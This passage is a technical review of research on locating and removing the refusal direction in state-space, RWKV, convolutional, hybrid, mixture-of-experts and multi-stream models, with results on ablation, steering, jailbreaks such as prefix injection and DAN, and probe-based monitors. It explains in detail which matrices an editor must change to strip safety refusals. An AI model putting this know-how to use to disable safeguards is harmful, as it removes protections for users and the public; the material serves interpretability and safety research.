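State-space, recurrent and convolutional layers replace attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens, whereas routed experts change the feed-forward part. A model has to carry the meaning of a request forward to the template tokens, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, and the models they tested used attention to do this. If the direction were a by-product of attention, a model without attention might have no refusal direction to delete.

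Developers replace attention mainly to save computation and memory. Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so it needs more computation and memory per token as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer does not, as Allen-Zhu notes in *Physics of Language Models* (2026).

### How a state-space layer works

A state-space layer keeps a summary of all earlier tokens in a fixed number of values, called the state. At each token it updates the state and then reads an output from it. In selective state-space layers, the kind that the Mamba family uses, the token itself determines how much of the state changes. Most of the evidence about refusal in such models comes from Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, who write the two steps as follows:

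h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

Here t numbers the tokens, x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A and D are fixed after training, while the layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from each token. The step size Δ_t sets how strongly the token changes the state, B_t sets how the input enters the state, and C_t sets which parts of the state the layer reads out. The last term, D x_t, carries the current input to the output without going through the state.

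Suppose all these quantities are single numbers, with A = −1, B = C = 1 and D = 0.5, and that the old state is 2 and the new input is 3. With a step size of 0.1, the layer keeps about 90% of the old state and adds 0.3, which gives a new state of 2.11 and an output of 3.61. With a step size of 2, it keeps only 14% of the old state and adds 6, which gives a new state of 6.27 and an output of 7.77. The larger the step size, the more the current token replaces the old state.

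An output matrix then turns the result into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The state can affect the rest of the model only through this matrix, so weight orthogonalization applies to the layer as it does to an attention block. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model, has fewer types of matrix to edit than a transformer because it has no separate feed-forward blocks.

Other recurrent designs differ in how they update their memory. Gated linear attention accumulates information, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has already stored. Each layer of RWKV, another recurrent family, has a time-mix block that brings in information from earlier tokens and a channel-mix block that acts as a feed-forward network. Both blocks write to the residual stream.

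### Hybrids and short convolutions

A fixed-size memory can make retrieval unreliable. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the recurrent ones could match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, but could not reliably retrieve a person's birth year from 500 tokens of background text. This may be why many developers build hybrids, which keep a few attention layers among the recurrent ones. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) gives two examples: Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 layers of Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba) and 6 attention layers, and Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. Zamba2-7B uses attention at only 13 of its 81 layers and saves further by sharing two sets of attention weights among those 13.

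Many of these models also contain a short convolution, which mixes each token with its immediate predecessors. Allen-Zhu writes the version that covers four tokens as

h′_t = w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3}

In this formula h_t can be any vector inside the model, not just the state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate, or channel, therefore mixes only with the same channel at neighbouring tokens. Suppose a channel has the value 4 at the current token and 2, 0 and 1 at the three before it, and its weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The result is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 2.3.

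Mamba, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet all apply such a convolution just after their input projections. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) adds that these built-in convolutions have no residual connection of their own. Their output reaches the residual stream only through the block's output matrix.

Some models keep the convolution and drop the recurrence. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models for phones and laptops in which most layers use a gated short convolution in place of attention. The convolution block computes three vectors from its input, multiplies two of them together, convolves the product over three tokens, multiplies the result by the third vector, and applies an output matrix. LFM2-1.2B has ten layers of this kind and six with attention. The largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, adds 32 experts to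 most of its layers. All of these parts write to the residual stream through output matrices, so in principle the usual edit applies to each.

No published study appears to have tested directional ablation on a convolutional model. People who share edited copies of LFM2 mostly report large drops in refusal, but these figures are self-reported. Results on Mamba are indirect evidence, since every Mamba layer contains a short convolution. The two kinds of model may be more alike than this shared component implies. Liquid AI searched over many combinations of layers and found that adding state-space or linear-attention layers to a model with short convolutions and a few attention layers did not improve its quality within the limits of a phone or laptop. Allen-Zhu found that extra convolutions let gated linear attention match Gated DeltaNet and outperform Mamba-2, which suggests that much of the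 added complexity in these designs only mixes neighbouring tokens.

LFM2 is closer to a transformer than to Mamba in that it relies on attention to carry information over long distances. Each of its ten convolution layers covers three tokens and so reaches back two, which means that all ten together reach back only 20. In any longer request, the six attention layers have to carry information from the start of the request to the template tokens. There is little reason to expect refusal to work very differently in LFM2 than in a transformer, though nobody has published a measurement that would settle it.

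Allen-Zhu reports that two recent, very large open mixture-of-experts models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, also convolve the outputs of their attention and feed-forward blocks before these are added to the residual stream. The convolution apparently comes after the output matrix. Because it rescales each channel separately, it can restore a direction that an edit has removed, just as normalising the output can. Editing the output matrices alone would therefore not remove r completely, but ablating the activations after the convolution would.

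### An early failure on RWKV

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, made the first published attempt to ablate refusal from a recurrent model. They used Hermes Eagle, a chat model built on version 5 of RWKV. When asked for help with a botnet, the ablated model produced digits, punctuation and fragments of words. Marshall and colleagues traced the failure to the ablation formula rather than to the recurrent architecture.

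Ablation sets an activation's component along r to zero, but that component usually isn't zero for requests the model would answer. In the earlier example, the harmless average (2, 0) has a component of 1.2 along r. If both averages lay another 100 units along r, their difference would be unchanged, and so would r, but ablation would subtract more than 100 units from both. The later layers would then receive activations unlike any in training. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that plain ablation was too strong an intervention in this RWKV model, though not in Llama 2.

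Their remedy treats refusal as an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant. It restores the component that harmless prompts have on average:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ)

where μ is the harmless average. In the example, the formula adds back 1.2r, so the harmful average moves from (5, 4) to (2, 0) and the harmless average stays where it is. With this correction, the same RWKV model gave a fluent answer to the botnet request. The model had a usable refusal direction all along, and the edit had moved activations to the wrong point on it. Dang and Ngo's later work on dense models deals with the same offset by correcting r instead.

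### Carrying a direction from one architecture to another

Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether models with attention and models without it represent refusal in the same way. Copying a direction from one model to another cannot answer this, because two separately trained models have no reason to use their coordinates for the same things. The copied refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the target's own, with a cosine of 0.01. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) applied a refusal direction from a model that fills in a whole text in parallel to one that writes from left to right, and it had no effect. They concluded that such representations depend on the architecture, but the direction would probably have failed anyway without a map between the two models' coordinates.

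Bosco and Srinivasan therefore fitted a map. They ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, rescaled each coordinate to a comparable size, and computed the rotation R that brings the source model's activations X_s as close as possible to the target's X_t:

minimise ‖R X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I

The condition means that R preserves all lengths and angles, so it can rotate the source model's space but not stretch it. A general linear map can stretch the space, and the one tested biased its outputs towards the target model's refusal direction regardless of the input. Even random directions, once mapped, had a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with that direction.

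The researchers first tested the rotation with a probe, a simple linear classifier. They trained it to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then used the rotation to apply it to those of Falcon-Mamba-7B. The score was the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The transferred probe scored 1.00, but so did a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself, which suggests the task was too easy. They then held out one category of harm at a time, fitted everything on the rest, and tested on the held-out category. On discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own probe fell to 0.78 and the transferred one to 0.75. Across eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing the two models' responses to different prompts,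 the transferred probe scored 0.33.

Bosco and Srinivasan go too far in taking this as proof that the two models share one representation. They argue that a rotation cannot create a direction, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, some rotation will carry any given direction onto any other. They also fitted the rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between those two groups was one of the main patterns it had to match, and mismatching the pairs may have scrambled that pattern. The agreement on unseen categories is harder to explain away, and shows at least that the same kinds of harm are easy or difficult for both models to recognise.

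The dispute matters less for removing refusal. The direction carried over from Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the one computed directly in Falcon-Mamba, so deleting one is almost the same as deleting the other.

### What happened when they removed it

Bosco and Srinivasan removed the transferred direction from the target model's activations while it processed harmful requests without a jailbreak. They did this at the write site, where a block produces its output, before that output is added to the stream. As a control, they put a random direction through the same map, made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction, and removed that instead. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to judge the answers. The table gives the attack success rates.

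| Target model and write site | Source of direction | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

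Falcon-Mamba gave the cleanest result. Removing the transferred direction worked as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%, and every answer remained coherent. Removing a random direction had no effect. Falcon-Mamba therefore has a refusal direction that a difference in means finds, even though the model has no attention.

An attack success rate of 44% is well short of complete removal, but results for ordinary transformers in the same study are a reason not to attribute the shortfall to the architecture. Removing a model's own direction in this set-up raised attack success from 2.5% to about 51% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.5% to 50% in Mistral-7B. Falcon-Mamba's increase of 31 percentage points falls between their increases of 48 and 24. Bosco and Srinivasan also intervened at only some of the layers, so the other layers could write the direction again.

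The model does not need the information about harm in the state-space layer's step size, Δ, in order to refuse. Δ was the obvious candidate for something refusal depends on that ablating the layer's output would miss, since it has no counterpart in a transformer and a probe could read harm from it almost as well as from the block's output (0.95 against 0.99). When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced Δ with a constant, so that it no longer varied with the text, the refusal rate barely moved, from 91.7% to 95.8% on 24 test generations, and a probe could read harm just as easily from the output.

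### The weaker evidence from RWKV-6

On RWKV-6, removing a random direction also raised attack success, from 3.0% to 32.3%. So up to 29 points of the 52-point rise might have come from disturbing the model at a sensitive place rather than from deleting refusal. The difference between the two directions is still larger than chance would explain, since the confidence intervals don't overlap when three runs, with 300 prompts in total, are pooled. But the researchers had only one safety-trained RWKV-6 model to test, and for both RWKV-6 and Zamba2 "removal" meant suppressing the direction at a tuned strength, which is looser than the exact projection in the ablation formula.

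The results also depend on how the answers are judged. With its refusal direction suppressed, RWKV-6 often began with an apology and then either helped or drifted into repetition. A check for refusal phrases near the start of the answer counted many of these as refusals. It found no refusal in 28.3% of answers with the refusal direction suppressed and 0.7% with the random one suppressed. The figures in the table come from Llama-Guard, which read the whole answer. Two human raters judged a small sample without knowing which condition each answer came from. They agreed that the model had complied in 17 of 28 cases with the refusal direction suppressed, but in only 1 of 17 with the random one. Llama-Guard may therefore have exaggerated the effect of the control. If so, the evidence from RWKV-6 is stronger than the table suggests, but 17 control answers are too few to replace the larger measurement.

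Bosco and Srinivasan added the refusal direction to RWKV-6's residual stream and found that even an addition four times the size of the stream's own activations changed neither the attack success rate nor the coherence of the text. Much smaller additions at the time-mix and channel-mix outputs did increase refusal. The lack of effect in the stream seems to conflict with the 2024 result on RWKV v5, where plain ablation in the stream wrecked the output. The models and the interventions differ, and the newer result rests on 40 prompts, so it is too early to say that RWKV's stream is insensitive.

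### Why the attention output was the wrong place in Zamba2

Zamba2 had both the strongest and the weakest results in the table. Suppressing the direction at the outputs of its Mamba layers raised attack success to 93.3%. Suppressing it at the attention outputs raised attack success only to 16.7%, too small a change to distinguish reliably from the control.

Bosco and Srinivasan first tested the Mamba layers at the strength that had worked for adding refusal. Attack success reached 100% with the refusal direction, but also 85% with the random one, and much of the text was incoherent. Llama-Guard evidently classified incoherent output as harmful. At a lower strength, where every output was coherent, attack success was 60% with the refusal direction and 5% with the random one. The 93.3% figure comes from an intermediate strength, where a small share of the answers failed the coherence check.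 The effect is therefore real, but its exact size depends on how much incoherence one tolerates.

The most likely explanation is the number of layers of each kind. Zamba2 has Mamba components at 68 layers and attention at 13. Bosco and Srinivasan measured how much activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts at each site, relative to their typical size there. A single Mamba output carried about as much signal as a single attention output, but across the whole model the Mamba outputs carried about seven times as much in total. The researchers did not test the explanation by changing the amount of signal directly, but it is consistent with the algebra of the edit. All these layers write to one stream, so the others can write back whatever an edit removes at 13 of them. A tool that edited only the attention matrices would therefore leave most of Zamba2's refusals in place, and the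 model could wrongly appear robust.

Codestral-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, distinguishes harmful requests internally about as well as Falcon-Mamba does, but seldom refuses them. Bosco and Srinivasan could not make it refuse at any intervention strength that left its text coherent. They attribute this to its light safety training, and their success with other state-space models suggests that the architecture is not the cause.

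### Political refusals in Qwen3-Next

Zamba2 is small by current standards. The largest hybrid with published results of this kind is Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model that combines recurrent layers, attention and routed experts. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied a different kind of refusal in this model, its refusal to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China. They added a vector to the activations at several layers during inference, rather than ablating a direction, and used a negative sign to reduce refusal and a positive one to increase it.

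Refusals on these topics are hard to recognise, because the model often gives an official-sounding answer that avoids the question. García-Ferrero and colleagues had another model score each answer, and counted evasion and propaganda as refusals. They then computed the vector from prompts with high and low scores. Instead of the plain difference in means d, they used a direction proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

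where Σ describes how the activations vary among prompts that the model answers and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks d along directions in which ordinary prompts already vary a great deal. They also gave more weight to the prompts with the clearest scores.

The vector lowered the refusal rate on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics from 92.35% to 23.82%. The researchers consider this full removal because some of the questions come close to incitement and a model might reasonably decline them. The model refused 99% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the same as before. Arithmetic scores hardly changed, but the score on engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%.

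The selectivity depended on how they computed the vector. A plain difference in means, taken only from prompts about China, cut political refusals to 33% but also lowered refusals on JailbreakBench to 81%. In two 4-billion-parameter models without experts, even the refined method lowered JailbreakBench refusals to 78% and 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a larger model with experts keeps different kinds of refusal further apart. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the experts from that of size, and they do not consider the recurrent layers, which are another difference between the models.

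Adding the vector with the opposite sign made the model refuse more. On questions about world politics, the refusal rate rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary requests, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. Trying to reach 100% made the model refuse most ordinary requests too.

The study shows that adding one vector at each of several layers can control a kind of refusal in a large model with both recurrent layers and experts. It does not show how easily the model's safety refusals could be removed, because the researchers tried to preserve them. However, the drop to 81% with the plainer method suggests that the same kind of intervention could reduce them.

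### Where to estimate a direction that restores refusal

A defender would also want to add refusal when a jailbreak has suppressed it, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that this works much better with some estimates of the refusal direction than with others. In the gate they built, a probe classifies the prompt once as harmful or not. If the probe classifies it as harmful, the gate adds the refusal direction throughout the answer.

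The gate was tested against prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to begin its answer by agreeing to help. With a direction estimated at the write site, attack success fell from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6. On Zamba2, it fell from 31.7% to 0% at the attention output and to 5% at the Mamba output. With a direction estimated in the residual stream, the same procedure mostly produced broken text.

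This might have been due to where they added the direction or how hard they pushed, since activations in the stream are much larger than the output of a single block. To separate these possibilities, they kept the size of the push constant, and found that the attack success rate depended on where they had estimated the direction. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction estimated at the write site gave a rate of 6% whether they added it there or in the stream. The two rates had to match because a Mamba block only adds its output to the stream. On Mistral the rates were 15% at the write site and 23% in the stream, a difference small enough to be chance. With a direction estimated in the stream, the rate rose to 48% on Mistral and 100% on Falcon-Mamba, though Falcon-Mamba's text had become incoherent.

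One plausible reason is that the stream contains the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, including many differences between harmful and harmless prompts that are unrelated to refusal. A single block's output contains fewer of these differences. The advantage is not specific to attention or recurrence, because the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, gave equally good directions in both transformers. In Falcon-Mamba, the researchers could restore refusal even by steering only the D x_t term, which carries nothing from earlier tokens, although the model then also refused more harmless requests.

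The finding does not undermine the earlier work on removal, which mostly estimated its directions in the residual stream. Ablation subtracts only the component already present along a direction, whereas adding a direction requires choosing a strength, and a poor direction does more damage as the strength rises. At low strengths, adding the residual-stream estimate also worked here, cutting attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 27.5% to 7.5% without degrading the text, but the usable range was narrow. Bosco and Srinivasan's removal experiments on RWKV-6 and Zamba2 also used directions taken from Llama's residual stream.

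The gate has little value as a defence. A program that returns a fixed refusal whenever the probe fires did just as well. The researchers measured the gate on 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba rose from 5% to 17.5%, and only about a tenth of the answers were still coherent. Neither the gate nor the program protects a model whose weights the attacker has downloaded.

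The probe is more useful, because a company that hosts a model can transfer its monitor to a new architecture instead of building a new one. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two ways of making a harm detector for Falcon-Mamba from 64 labelled prompts. One computed a direction from those prompts alone, and the other used them to fit a map from Llama, for which plenty of labelled examples already existed. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector transferred from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category held out from both, compared with 62.8% for the one built from scratch. The two performed equally well on familiar categories.

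Such a monitor still needs testing on each new model. On RWKV-6, a role-play jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now") cut the probe's detection rate on harmful prompts from 100% to zero, and a probe carried over from Llama missed them too. At Zamba2's Mamba output, the probe flagged every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template, and retraining it on such prompts did not help. Suppressing the direction at that same site removed refusal most completely, so the best place to control refusal in a hybrid may be a poor place to monitor it.

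## Models with several residual streams

Routed experts and recurrent layers change what a block computes, but every model so far adds the result to one residual stream per token. Some recent models keep several streams for each token and mix them from layer to layer. This breaks the first assumption behind weight orthogonalization, that the refusal direction r must be kept out of a single vector x. If mixing could rebuild r from other directions, editing the matrices that write to the streams would not be enough to keep r out.

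### How hyper-connections work

An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its residual stream at full strength. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lets the model learn these strengths and gives it several streams, so that it can hold different combinations of earlier outputs at once. The model copies each token's embedding into n streams at the start and adds the streams together after the last layer. A version of OLMoE with four streams learned 1.8 times as fast as the original. In a smaller dense model, learned strengths with a single stream brought no improvement, and eight streams were hardly better than four.

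For one token, the streams form a matrix X with n rows, one per stream, and d columns, one per feature (a coordinate of the vector). Each attention or feed-forward block F updates this matrix as follows:

f = F(AX)

X_next = BX + Cf

The read map A is a row of n weights, so AX is a weighted sum of the streams, a single vector of the usual length. The block processes that vector and produces one output, f. The write map C is a column of n weights, and Cf adds a scaled copy of f to each stream. The n-by-n mixing matrix B replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all the streams. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. In most versions, the model computes the weights partly from the streams, so they vary from token to token.

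Because the blocks still work on single vectors, the design adds little computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, reports that a dense model with 7 billion parameters needs 13.38 billion operations per token instead of 13.36 billion. Storing the extra streams and moving them through memory adds more overhead than the extra arithmetic does.

The original design was unstable in large models because a signal passes through another mixing matrix at every block. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the combined matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. Its design, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), therefore requires every entry of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the sum of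 the streams unchanged. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, so stacking many layers doesn't amplify the signal. The model approximates the constraint by rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times, which kept the largest amplification to about 1.6. Training with four streams took 6.7% longer than with one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues work, then used mHC in its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both keep four streams per token and also have routed experts.

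### Why mixing cannot bring back a deleted direction

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that mHC only multiplies whole streams by scalars and adds them. Neither operation can create a direction that was absent from all the streams.

To see this in the formula, write r as a column of d numbers. The product Xr then lists the component of each stream along r. Suppose that all these components are zero, and that the block's output has no component along r either, because somebody has edited its output matrix. Then

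X_next r = B(Xr) + C(f·r) = 0

B combines streams and r combines features, so either can multiply X first with the same result. The vector that the next block reads has no component along r either, since AXr = 0. As in the single-stream proof, the condition then carries over from block to block if the embedding table has no component along r.

With r = (0.6, 0.8) again, the streams (0.8, −0.6) and (−1.6, 1.2) have no component along r. If B has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the mixed streams are 0.7 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0.3 × (−1.6, 1.2) = (0.08, −0.06) and, similarly, (−0.88, 0.66). Suppose the block originally wrote (2, 1), which the edit turns into (0.8, −0.6). The write map scales this output by 1.5 for the first stream and 0.5 for the second, and adding the results to the mixed streams gives (1.28, −0.96) and (−0.48, 0.36). Their components along r are 0.768 − 0.768 and −0.288 + 0.288,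 both zero.

If the editor had missed this block, its output (2, 1) would have added 3 units of r to one stream and 1 unit to the other. Later mixing would have spread those units between the streams. An overlooked matrix is therefore no less harmful to the edit in a model with several streams than in an ordinary model.

The argument does not require rows and columns to sum to one, so it also holds for the unconstrained matrices of 2024. It holds, too, for weights that change with every token. The model computes those weights from the streams, so deleting r can alter them, just as it can alter the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. But an edited model computes the same weights as a model with r deleted from every stream after every update, so the two methods remain equivalent.

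The argument holds more fully for some newer variants than for others. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash computes each block's read weights one block earlier, according to Raschka, but it still uses one weight per stream, so the argument still holds. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a different design from Alibaba's Qwen team, called Gated Residual, which has four streams and no mixing matrix. Each block adds its output to every stream with a single weight per stream, as in mHC, but it reads the streams through a gate that scales each feature separately. If a stream contains (0.8, −0.6) and the gate multiplies its features by 1 and 0.5, the block reads (0.8, −0.3), which has a component of 0.24 along r.

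The 0.24 does not restore the deleted refusal signal, because the stored streams still contain no r and the gate can only work with what they contain. Ordinary transformers also rescale what a block reads, and ablation still works on them, so this is less of an obstacle than it looks. Scaling features separately on the way into the streams would matter more. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) propose scaling the features of each starting copy of the embedding by slightly different amounts, to encourage the streams to take on different roles. In a model built this way, the scaling could put a little of r into the streams even after r has been removed from the embedding table.

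As with ordinary models, the algebra cannot prove that a multi-stream model has a single refusal direction, that an editor can estimate it well, or that an editor can find every matrix that writes to the streams. A difference in means needs one vector per prompt. An ordinary model has one residual vector, but the model now has four, so an editor must choose which to use. Every block adds the same output f to all four streams in different proportions, so estimates from different streams may differ. Taking the estimate at the write site avoids this choice, because a block's output is still a single vector there.

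### How trained models use their streams

Whether that choice matters depends on how much the streams diverge during training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* They ran the model on 512 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and recorded the read, write and mixing weights at 86 sites, the attention block and the feed-forward block in each of the 43 layers.

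To express how widely a block spreads its reading or writing, they scaled its four weights to add up to one and computed

effective number of streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

Equal weights give 4, and putting all the weight on one stream gives 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash the average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical site effectively uses about two of its four streams. The measure counts only the weights, so it can understate the contribution of a stream with a small weight but large activations.

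Two of the streams received the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sites in the first half of the network, and the other two did so at 36 of the 42 sites in the second half. The streams start as identical copies, but their average cosine similarity falls to 0.40 after the first layer. Estimates of the refusal direction from different streams could therefore differ noticeably, although nobody has compared them in this model.

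Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights while the model ran to find out which ones it needed. When each block kept only its three largest read weights or its three largest write weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by less than 3%. With only the two largest, it rose by 12 to 14%, and keeping only the two largest write weights cut the model's score on a school arithmetic test from 96% to 58%. An effective number of two therefore doesn't mean the model can do without the other two streams.

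Mixing by B matters mostly in the early layers. Replacing B with the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged, raised perplexity by 41% in the first half of the network and by 1.9% in the second half. Most exchange between streams in the later layers must therefore go through the blocks, which read from and write to several streams. An edit to the blocks' output matrices applies to this exchange.

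In the smaller models that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, which had at most a few hundred million parameters, one stream dominated both reading and writing and held most of the interpretable features. In practice, these models were close to having a single residual stream. The Qwen team found that in its Gated Residual models, one stream preserved the outputs of the earliest blocks for later blocks to read, while the other three mostly carried information over a few layers.

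These measurements of weights and similarities don't show whether one stream could replace another. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervention in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, set two of its streams to zero at one layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two streams and measured again. They did this for every pair of streams and averaged the results over the layers. To keep the comparison fair, they fixed the mixing matrices at their values from a run with no streams zeroed.

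Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage, depending on the pair. Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. The difference was larger for streams 0 and 1, where restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 59%, so losing stream 0 did more damage. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which both streams were needed and neither was of much use alone.

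If refusal is stored this redundantly, deleting r from one stream would leave usable copies in the others. Weight orthogonalization avoids this problem because it removes r from a block's output before the write map distributes that output. However, the experiment provides little direct evidence about refusal. Peng and colleagues trained the model only to continue text, and it passed a check of factual knowledge on just 65 of 21,919 prompts.

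A developer could try to eliminate redundancy by confining refusal to its own stream, but that stream would still receive its contents from the same output matrices as the others, so editing those matrices would remove r from it too. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) made a comparable separation in search models, training some streams to match exact words and others to match meaning. The two groups of streams diverged in the last few layers.

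### A refusal test on a four-stream model

Shi and colleagues tested directional ablation on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that combines most of the features covered so far. It has four mHC streams, 288 routed experts in most layers, and linear attention in place of ordinary attention in 34 of its 45 layers. They used the model's own weights to collapse the four streams into one vector, computed a single difference in means, and removed that direction from every matrix that writes to the streams.

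The edited model's refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests were between 8 and 48%, down from between 51 and 100% for the original model. The rate fell from 94% to 15% on JailbreakBench and from 92% to 17% on HarmBench. Of the 546 requests that only the original model refused, the edited model answered 537 and reached the length limit on the other 9. Results were similar on prompts not used to estimate the direction. Scores on four tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed by at most one percentage point, although the samples were too small to rule out a drop of nearly four points on MMLU.

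As a control, Shi and colleagues deleted a random direction perpendicular to r. JailbreakBench refusals stayed at 92%, whereas deleting r in the same set-up lowered them to 19%. They tried only one random direction, but the difference is much larger than in RWKV-6.

They also tested which groups of matrices the edit needed, by deleting r at runtime from the outputs of one or more groups. The table gives the refusal rates on 256 harmful prompts. "Dense and shared" refers to the feed-forward networks that process every token.

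| Outputs from which r was deleted | Refusal rate | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | – |
| Attention | 91.0% | 3.9 |
| Dense and shared | 93.4% | 1.6 |
| Routed experts | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Attention, dense and shared | 88.3% | 6.6 |
| Dense and shared, routed experts | 65.4% | 29.5 |
| Attention, routed experts | 40.8% | 54.1 |
| All three | 17.3% | 77.6 |

Editing the three groups separately gives reductions in the refusal rate that total only 20 points, while editing them together lowers it by nearly 78. As in Zamba2, this is probably because the unedited groups can still write the refusal signal to the streams. The result is also a reason to be wary of asking where in a model refusal is located. Editing attention alone has almost no effect, but adding it to an edit of the routed experts lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 41%.

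Tools written for dense models typically find only the attention, dense and shared matrices of GLM-5.3-Flash. They miss the routed experts, which hold 99% of the matrices that write to the streams, so the edited model still refuses 88% of harmful requests. A user might wrongly attribute these refusals to the model's four residual streams.

Deleting r from every block's output at runtime left a refusal rate of 17%, while deleting it only at the end of each layer left 27%. Shi and colleagues suggest that with the second method, the feed-forward block can still read r from the attention output of its own layer and use it before it is deleted. This is consistent with the equivalence between editing weights and ablating activations, which requires deletion after every write. The same thing can happen in a model with one residual stream. Having several streams may widen the gap, but the experiment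 doesn't isolate their effect.

### What the edit left behind

The edited model still refused harmful requests on some subjects far more often than on others. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, it refused 62% of those about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, it refused none of the 31 requests about computer intrusion.

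Some subjects may be resistant because refusals on them depend on other directions. Shi and colleagues tested this by estimating new directions only from prompts about violence, sexual content and hate, and deleting 1 to 12 of them at once. Refusals on such prompts fell from 99% to between 20 and 47%, but deleting more directions did not steadily lower the rate. The lowest figures are partly misleading because deleting more directions left up to a fifth of the answers unfinished.

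There isn't enough evidence to attribute the remaining refusals to the streams. Shi and colleagues had no single-stream version of GLM-5.3-Flash to compare it with, and ablation leaves some refusals in dense models too. The safety training may have been more thorough on these subjects, or refusal on them may not be confined to a few directions. A rise in unfinished answers suggests that deleting more directions eventually damages the model.

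Rounding also causes part of the shortfall in the stored model. GLM-5.3-Flash stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers, and rounding an edited matrix back to 8 bits restores some of the component that the edit removed. In one comparison, deleting r exactly at runtime left 3% of requests refused, while the best stored copy still refused 9%. The algebra does not account for this incomplete removal because it assumes exact numbers.

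The study also covers only one model, and its authors work for a company that has published an edited copy of that model, so they have an interest in the results. Another language model judged the answers without any human check, and it recorded only whether the tested model complied, not how useful its answers were. All the tests ran at low reasoning effort. Long reasoning seemed to be the main obstacle to ablation in GPT-OSS 20B, but its effect in a multi-stream model has not been measured.

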